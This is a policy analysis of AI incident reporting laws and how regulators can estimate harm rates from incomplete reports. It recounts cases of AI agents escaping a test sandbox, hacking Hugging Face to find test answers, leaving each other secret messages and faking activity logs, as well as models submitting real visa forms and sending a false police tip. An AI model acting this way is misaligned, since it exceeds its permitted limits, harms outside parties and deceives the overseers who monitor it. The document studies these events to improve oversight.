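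| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |

Both EU duties concern "serious incidents". These include death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding.

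Article 55 covers models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. It has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

Article 73 covers systems such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. It could eventually lead to reports of cases like the biased credit-scoring model, because a violation of fundamental rights is reportable even if nobody is hurt. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the EU will receive reports mainly from the companies that build the largest models, and far fewer from those that use AI to make decisions about people.

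The two American laws apply to anyone who has trained a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They require reports of "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost the same way. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
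- The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
- The model contributes to a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

California's version of the last item leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

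Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. According to the text of California's law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, everyone fills in the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Its yearly report to the legislature covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the report may leave out real incidents that the public reported.

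Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. Journalists used such requests to learn about ChatGPT users' complaints to the FTC, but they can't use them to obtain these reports.

New York's deadline is stricter than California's in both its length and its starting point. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, the maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller ones must report but don't face it. Illinois has passed a similar law, also with a 72-hour deadline, that takes effect at the start of 2027.

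### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility days later.

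The victim therefore detected the incident before the developer did, although the test was the developer's own. OpenAI did have some warning. It has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California's law did not apply. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the only category that came close to applying was deception. Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

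Faked logs look like deception of the developer, but a report would still have depended on judging whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and whether the exception for evaluations applied. KQED thinks the exception applies, although OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The office still held its position in September, when it told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

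OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach met the definition, since it did not obviously cause any of the listed harms.

The notification was at most a starting point for the regulator. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the office had asked both companies about agents that hacked outside organisations, because it considered the documents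 they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events at all, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

OpenAI's later conduct shows how much discretion an unclear reporting threshold gives a company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but anyone counting formal reports would have missed it.

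### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in October 2026. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

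The table adds two cases that Fischer and Presta describe, and gives the main point at which reporting failed in each.

| Case | Main failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Detection, then threshold | The victim noticed first, and California's law did not apply |
| RubyGems | Threshold | OpenAI filed no formal EU report, and the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be |
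| Visa applications | Threshold | No American law clearly required a report, but Anthropic told the government anyway |
| False police tip | Detection | Anthropic took about two months to notice |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal | Disclosure | OpenAI knew for a month, then emailed a general public inbox |
| Gemini's hacks of three companies during an outside lab's test | Disclosure | Google told the public after nearly two months, when The Wall Street Journal asked |

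A reporting deadline can fix only some of these failures. The model sent the police tip in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered the tip, Anthropic would probably have met the deadline, and the police would still have waited about two months. New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened the wait by a few days at most. To shorten the rest of the wait, a regulator would have to require developers to search their test logs regularly, since a reporting deadline gives them no reason to look sooner.

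A deadline would have helped only in the Australian case. OpenAI had found the breach but was waiting to finish its internal investigation before sharing its findings. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A rule requiring a report to a named recipient within 72 hours would have got those findings to the government about four weeks earlier.

More cases appeared once companies started looking. When OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach in July, only it and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. KQED warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to report. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards, and one at Google came out later. Similarly, after Arthur Andersen collapsed, new auditors found accounting misconduct that had existed all along. Extra scrutiny seems to have uncovered AI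 incidents that developers had missed, as well as ones they had kept quiet.

### The federal government's demand

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that may apply in some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may fall under none of these rules if no data leaked and nobody lost money.

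In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put an official from the Department of War in charge of designing a disclosure process. A day later the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test agents. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report agents that break out, so the White House's demand had no clear legal force.

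The voluntary practices nevertheless contain a better definition than either state law. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and thereby compromises its operator's limits on the task or human oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. It excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. An event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a near miss, and developers can share both with the three agencies.

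Under the practices, developers should also keep logs that are hard to alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. California requires much less: a date and a short statement.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would be a step towards a permanent system. McGregor says it was introduced in mid-June 2026, is meant to define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities and near-synonyms such as "accidents" and "failures" to catastrophes, and sets out a path to federal incident reporting that begins with voluntary steps. Common terms would matter a good deal, because Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, and the laws and voluntary practices now in use have made differences between definitions more consequential. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless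 both houses pass it first.

McGregor hopes that governments will start with security incidents, as H.R. 9333 would allow. The case for doing so grew stronger about three weeks after McGregor published this advice, when Hugging Face announced its breach. Hugging Face could detect and announce the attack quickly because companies already watch for intrusions and have established ways of disclosing them. A police department has no comparable routine for a false tip from an AI model.

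The drawback is that a government could mistake a count of security incidents for a count of all AI incidents. McGregor proposes labeling the data as AI security-incident data. The label would help readers of the data, but not people harmed in other ways before the system expands.

### How much harm should trigger a report

OpenAI opposed California's earlier, stricter AI safety bill but has asked the state to widen SB 53. It wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The next table applies this proposal and the existing definitions to four events. The entries are judgements about how the wording would apply, except for the California officials' view of Hugging Face.

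| Event | California and New York | EU, Article 55 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal voluntary practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Model submits real visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Model sends the police a false tip | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| ChatGPT reinforces Allan Brooks's delusion | No | Only if it counts as serious harm to health | No | No |

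OpenAI's proposal would cover little beyond the event that embarrassed the company. The federal definition covers more, but only when an agent exceeds its operator's limits. Brooks's chatbot was talking to a user, as its operator had built it to do. Even a death after months of such conversations might not be reportable in California, because nobody would have lost control of the model in the usual sense.

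A high threshold does have advantages. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for concentrating on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms, and expects the reports to help lawmakers refine the rules later. A narrow law also keeps the regulator from being flooded with trivial reports, as happened with banks' money-laundering reports. Fraud data suggest that a high threshold could still capture most of the damage, since losses of $10,000 or more made up 93% of the dollar losses reported to the FTC in 2024.

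However, a $10,000 threshold would also have excluded 87% of the people who reported a loss, and with them most of the evidence about what fraudsters do to ordinary consumers. Thresholds based on total damage can also miss small losses spread over many victims. The largest of the nine frauds in Raval's study took an average of $40 to $90 from each of 12.3 million people, or roughly $490 million to $1.1 billion in total. If an AI agent had stolen that money, the theft would have reached California's $1 billion threshold only near the top of that range, and only if the state treated it as a single incident.

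Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Two agents might escape from a test because of the same fault, one into an AI company's servers and the other into a hospital's. Only the second is likely to injure someone, but an engineer could learn as much from the first. That is the best argument for including near misses, as *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends. GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where nearly all of the 2026 cases occurred.

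Large frontier developers already send California a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the state's reporting portal. The state could ask them to add the number of control incidents, near misses and test runs to that summary, and require detailed reports only for the serious cases.

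California has time to make such changes. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They say the state still has to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. The state's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Since no known breakout has clearly met the threshold, that report could be almost empty after a year in which several developers' agents hacked outside organisations.

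### Reports from outside the developer

All of these laws rely mainly on reports from the company whose system went wrong. Fraud victims do something similar when they complain only to the seller, which leaves much of the evidence with the people who cheated them. AI developers are not fraudsters, but they also have reasons to say little, such as the risk of lawsuits. Companies had reported under 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

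Companies report much more readily when someone else is at fault. British banks and fraud-prevention bodies, which report crimes committed by other people, send the national fraud service about four times as many reports as victims do. The nearest equivalents for AI are organisations that an agent attacks or misleads, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, and businesses that use a model they did not build.

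Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make the fullest case for bringing in such organisations. Developers can't see what people do with a model once anyone can download it, so somebody else has to report the harm. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law that covers only models trained with a lot of computing power could miss a harmful agent built on a smaller model. Matias and Zhang would instead base the duty to report on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate.

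A small business often won't know whether its AI supplier, its own settings or an employee caused a problem. If the law fined it for reporting late, it might report every odd result. Matias and Zhang want common standards for incident reports and systems that make reporting cheaper. It would also make sense to require reports only from businesses that use AI where mistakes are dangerous, such as hospitals, and let others report voluntarily.

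California and New York already accept reports from anyone, but their forms suit developers better than victims. A victim has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which may depend on which model was responsible and what its developer was doing at the time. When Hugging Face first announced its breach, it could describe an automated attacker, but the public did not yet know that the attacker was OpenAI's. More reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which GovAI has called for, would help. Until then, the form should let victims describe what happened and let the regulator classify it, much as a fraud agency could ask victims what they heard and let analysts decide whether AI produced it.

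### Who investigates

A developer that reports its own incident also controls how the incident is explained. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they found the evidence of secret messages and faked logs. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. According to Mission Local, these limits left open what OpenAI knew and when.

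GovAI therefore recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The regulator would presumably set the questions, so a company could not rule out questions about its own management. GovAI also wants developers to plan how to fix what went wrong, regulators to check that the plans are carried out, and everyone to share the lessons across the industry. A thorough inquiry can also reveal organisational risks, as happened after the first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving car.

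California may soon have more people able to investigate AI accidents. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a law, signed in September, under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. Reviewing a model before an accident differs from investigating the accident afterwards, but it requires much of the same expertise. If developers choose and pay these organisations, the state will need rules against conflicts of interest.

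Investigations are expensive, so they have to be rare. They can begin only after someone has detected the incident, and by then the evidence may be gone. If Anthropic had kept its test logs for only 30 days, nobody could have used them in late September to reconstruct why a model had sent the police a false tip in July. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve, and compulsory investigations would depend on that requirement.

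## What a regulator can infer from AI incident reports

An AI regulator with a year of reports from developers, users and the press can safely draw some conclusions even if it doesn't know how many incidents went unreported. Other conclusions, such as whether a product has become more dangerous, depend on numbers that the reports don't contain.

### What reports establish on their own

One well-documented report is enough to show that a type of harm exists. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 accounts of delusions and other harms, some of them from people who knew the person affected. Because people chose whether to send these accounts, a regulator can't use their number to estimate how common such harm is. The accounts are also a poor guide to which chatbots cause the harm, because the chatbots involved differ between groups of accounts. The companion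 service Character.AI was involved in 13 of one group of 95 accounts but only two of the other 90.

Some details in free-text accounts can be coded more reliably than others. Agreement on the coding was perfect for deaths by suicide but only 0.27 for harm to others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A regulator that sorts free-text reports should check agreement for each type of harm before it publishes totals by type.

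Distinct, verified cases also give a minimum number of events. Mengesha and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union documented two wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition each year from 2022 to 2024. The true number could be far higher. Seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 face searches by April 2023, and nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them.

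Incident reports give a minimum count, and a rise in that count is not evidence that the total has risen. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for such wrongful arrests, it found six for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024, while the civil liberties group's yearly count stayed at two. The researchers declined to say whether wrongful arrests had increased.

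Reports can also help an investigator decide where to look. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Complaints that started that week would have pointed to the update, but could not have explained why it had this effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several training changes had combined badly although each had looked beneficial alone. Public reports rarely include the records that would help explain a failure by an AI agent, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

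### The denominator problem

A regulator has to divide a count of harms by exposure to get a rate, but nobody has measured exposure for most uses of AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. For example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

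Even with good records, a regulator has to choose what to count. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in health care. The table applies them to two invented hospitals, each with 20 adverse outcomes in a year.

| Denominator | Hospital A | Hospital B | Outcomes per 1,000, A | Outcomes per 1,000, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output of the AI system, seen or unseen | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
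| Decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patient encounters in which an AI system was active | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 0.5 |

Hospital A looks five times as safe as Hospital B by the first measure and four times as dangerous by the last. Decisions are probably the best denominator for comparing hospitals, because they are where AI can change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't flag them, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. The regulator should choose the denominator before it sees the results, since each hospital will prefer the one that makes it look safest.

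These rates would not show that AI caused the outcomes without a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not use AI. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group.

The same rate can also have different causes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. Suppose Hospital A's system gives bad advice in 1% of decisions and staff catch 96% of it, while Hospital B's gives bad advice in 0.05% and staff catch only 20%. Both have 0.4 adverse outcomes per 1,000 decisions. Hospital A needs a better system and Hospital B needs better checks, but the regulator would need near-miss reports to see the difference.

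Comparisons between companies are harder still. Waymo, the robotaxi company, accounts for 68% of American crash reports for driverless cars but only about 49% of the miles, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite, which works out to about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the rest of the industry. Waymo's cars may be no more dangerous, because they may drive more on crowded city streets, Waymo may report minor bumps more fully, or the two percentages may cover different periods. A fairer comparison would use only crashes on similar roads that a company can hardly overlook, such as those that put someone in hospital.

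### When reports double

The same difficulty makes it hard to tell from reports whether harm is becoming more or less common. Take again the chatbot that has a million conversations a year and harms users in one of every thousand. If 5% of those 1,000 harms are reported, the regulator receives 50 reports. The next year it receives 100, and the number of conversations has risen by half. The developer has also made its report button easier to find, so the reporting rate may have stayed at 5% or risen to as much as 10%.

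| | Conversations | Reports | Reporting rate | Harmful events | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Second year, same reporting | 1,500,000 | 100 | 5% | 2,000 | 1.33 |
| Second year, better reporting | 1,500,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.67 |

In general,

change in harm rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in reporting rate)

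where each change is the second year's figure divided by the first year's. Here the harm rate changed by a factor of somewhere between 0.67 and 1.33, so the regulator can't tell whether the chatbot became safer or more dangerous. The two effects cancel at a reporting rate of 6.7%, and few regulators could distinguish 6.7% from 5%.

If the regulator is confident that the reporting rate didn't fall, it can still conclude that the harm rate rose by at most a third. If it is confident that the reporting rate no more than doubled, it would need more than 150 reports to be sure that the harm rate had risen. Announcing such a threshold in advance would keep it from reacting to every bad quarter.

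A 50% rise in exposure is realistic but uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. But Pew changed its question between the surveys. In 2024, it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. Pew also counted people rather than conversations, so if the average user now talks to chatbots twice as often, exposure has roughly tripled.

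### What the unreported cases could change

A regulator that knows little about the missing cases can calculate the best and worst results they could produce. The economist Charles Manski developed these bounds for selected data, and Srivastava and Sah suggest that his methods could be used with AI incident databases.

Suppose 70% of the incidents reported to a regulator involve chatbots. If *r* is the overall reporting rate and *s* is the chatbots' share of reported incidents, then their share of all incidents lies between

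*r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

The lower limit assumes that no unreported incident involved a chatbot, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did.

| Reporting rate | Chatbots' true share of incidents |
|---|---|
| 91% | 64% to 73% |
| 50% | 35% to 85% |
| 5% | 3.5% to 98.5% |

A regulator can draw useful conclusions about the mix of incidents if the reporting rate, *r*, is 91%, as estimated for collisions between birds or other wildlife and commercial aircraft. If *r* is 5%, the regulator can infer almost nothing about the mix, however many reports arrive. The calculation assumes only that the regulator knows *r* and that each report describes one real event.

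The range narrows a great deal if we also assume that chatbot incidents are between half and twice as likely as other incidents to reach the regulator. Their true share then lies between 54% and 82%, whatever the overall reporting rate. But official reporting rates for debt-relief and weight-loss fraud differed at least twentyfold, which suggests that a factor of two is too optimistic. With a factor of twenty, the range widens to between 10% and 98%. A regulator that publishes a narrow range should therefore state the assumption behind it.

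### Counting the overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the number of missing events from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose a regulator's list has 120 incidents, a hospital group's has 80, and 24 are on both. The regulator's list contains 24 of the hospitals' 80 incidents, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all incidents too, there must be 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400. As a formula,

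total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

The two lists together name 176 different incidents, so 224 of the estimated 400 are on neither. Because few incidents are on both lists, chance alone would put the 95% range for the total at roughly 280 to 520.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event over the same period, that incidents appearing on both have been matched correctly, and that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The last assumption fails badly for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which probably draw on much the same news. If the two lists came from them, the 400 would estimate only the number of incidents that reached the news. If one incident in ten did, the true total would be 4,000.

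Poor matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If the analyst had recognised only 12 of the 24 shared incidents, perhaps because the lists used different names for the product, the estimate would have doubled to 800. It would also be too high if people who complained to the developer saw no need to tell the regulator, just as some fraud victims see no need to report the crime elsewhere after telling their bank.

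A regulator could get more from the method by comparing its own complaints with records collected for another purpose, such as hospital admissions. Severe cases would still be more likely to appear in both, so the regulator should estimate severe and mild harm separately. Even then, I would treat the result as a rough minimum unless the lists had clearly independent sources.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

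Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure from whatever public data exist, so they don't have to rely on a reporting rate. Their method begins with a narrowly worded question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the time period. The analyst then looks for an authoritative count and, if there isn't one, combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

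The two trends place each question in one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The categories describe only direction, so total harm can be large and growing even in a case classed as mitigating, as in both of the researchers' main examples.

| | Harm | Exposure | Harm rate |
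|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, 2024 | 537 crashes | 57 million miles | 9.4 per million miles |
| Driverless cars, 2025 | 1,021 crashes | 187 million miles | 5.4 per million miles |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 | 2.4 million conversations with a harmful response | 4 million relevant conversations | 60% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2025 | 4 million | 12 million | 33% |

The evidence behind these two falling rates is very different.

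#### Driverless cars

American law requires companies to report a crash if the vehicle's automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for instance if it caused certain property damage, triggered an airbag or put someone in hospital. The count of crashes is therefore fairly good, although two companies may report the same crash. If the rules on which crashes to report changed, counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

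Even for driverless cars, where Santoro says the denominator problem largely does not exist, the researchers had trouble determining annual mileage because the industry association's totals didn't match calendar years. To estimate miles in 2025, they started from milestones that Waymo had posted on X and assumed that Waymo had driven about 58% of all driverless miles, midway between its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). If Waymo's share was 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and if it was 68%, about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate probably fell, though the size of the drop is uncertain.

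The average crash rate can fall without any company's cars becoming safer, if companies with low crash rates come to drive a larger share of the miles. A regulator with each company's mileage could check this in an afternoon.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues made their chatbot estimate without incident reports. They took OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to estimates of how many Americans use any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's ratings of its own models to estimate how often the response was harmful, meaning that it encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September,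 and 8% from October.

The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by these percentages. Any error in the 0.15% or in the number of users therefore changes harm and exposure by the same proportion and leaves the rate unchanged. The fall from 60% to 33% is based only on averages of OpenAI's own ratings, so it isn't an independent check on whether its safeguards worked.

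The ratings came from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so applying them to every relevant conversation may overstate the harm. OpenAI presented some ratings only in graphs or as relative changes. It also released no comparable ratings for other companies' chatbots, which had about 40% of the traffic by the end of 2025. If those chatbots had not improved and held 40% of the conversations throughout 2025, the overall rate would still have fallen, but only to about 44%. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the rate fell, provided that OpenAI rated its own models consistently, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

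Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The yearly total still rose about 1.7-fold because use grew quickly in the first seven months of 2025, before the better models arrived. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator relying only on yearly totals might demand new safeguards months after harmful conversations had declined.

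#### How sure the method is

The researchers express their uncertainty by giving each estimate a factor *u*. They assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. A computer then draws many random values for harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) in each year and calculates

change in harm rate = ln(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) − ln(*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

A negative result means the rate fell. Results within 0.05 of zero count as unclassifiable, and a further adjustment moves weight to that category when the draws differ in direction.

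For driverless cars, they set *u* at 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles, which gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. For chatbots, they set it at 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which gave weights of 59% for "mitigating", 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable". They chose these factors by judgement, so the weights are not measured probabilities. The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, which makes little sense for chatbots because one figure was derived from the other. It overstates some of the uncertainty and leaves out the possibility that OpenAI changed how it rated responses.

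A strength of the method is that analysts can withhold a conclusion when the data don't support one. Mengesha and colleagues gave no trend for cyberattacks on large financial firms because they could not estimate how many attacks there were or how many breaches involved AI. For deepfake investment scams, they judged with low confidence that both harm and exposure were rising, but they could not tell which was rising faster, so they left that question unclassified.

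### When a stable bias does not cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods measured in the same way. The algebra is right. If the same share of harms is reported in both years, whether 1% or 50%, a doubling of reports means a doubling of harms.

A stable reporting error preserves the percentage change in incidents only if it multiplies the true figure. Suppose a regulator receives 900 mistaken reports every year, and genuine reports rise from 100 to 200. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, so a doubling of harm looks like a 10% increase, even though the number of mistaken reports stayed the same.

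Even if the reporting rate for each type of harm is stable, the number of reports can misrepresent the growth in harm when the mix of harms changes. Suppose a regulator receives reports of half of chatbot-related deaths and 1% of cases of severe distress. In the first year, 20 deaths and 1,000 cases of distress produce 20 reports. In the second, 20 deaths and 3,000 cases of distress produce 40. Reports have doubled, while harmful events have nearly tripled. The overall reporting rate fell from 2.0% to 1.3%, even though nobody became less willing to report.

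Often the bias isn't stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems with an index of their use. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index includes the numbers of users and messages, and companies' spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

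The researchers tested this result by leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single source, but this test would miss a bias that several sources share. Volunteers and editors limit how many incidents enter the AI Incident Database, and courts are slow, so counts of incidents and court cases would lag behind a 19-fold rise in use even if AI had become no safer. For the true rate to have stayed the same, the share of incidents reported would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is a much larger problem for the database than the extra reports that media attention brings.

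One comparison does not rely on news reports. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's index of content-moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison has a different bias, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations, and many of the actions stopped harm before it happened. It also covers only one year. Even so, the contrast with the 80% fall suggests that much of that larger fall may come from how the incidents were counted.

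A regulator should therefore ask what could have changed the reporting rate before it relies on cancellation. A new form, a famous lawsuit or a change in the law would each be enough to change it. The jump in British banks' fraud reports, which came mainly from closer engagement with their trade body, shows how large such an effect can be.

### Surveys of harm from AI

Surveys could measure harm without relying on incident reports. Several have tried to measure harm from AI, but none is nearly as good as the better fraud surveys.

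| Survey | Respondents | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel | 67% had experienced an online harm that may have involved AI "a few times" |
| Uswitch, 2026 | UK adults | 23% of AI users said wrong chatbot advice had caused them a real problem |
| Malwarebytes, 2026 | 1,500 adults in five countries | 50% had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year |

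The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) has the most careful sample, with 62% of the people invited taking part. The survey covered false information, financial fraud or scams, deepfakes, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Someone who scrolled past a deepfake of a politician could count the same as someone who lost their savings. For each harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. The 67% figure therefore measures contact with suspicious or harmful content, and a regulator could not use it as the number of AI incidents.

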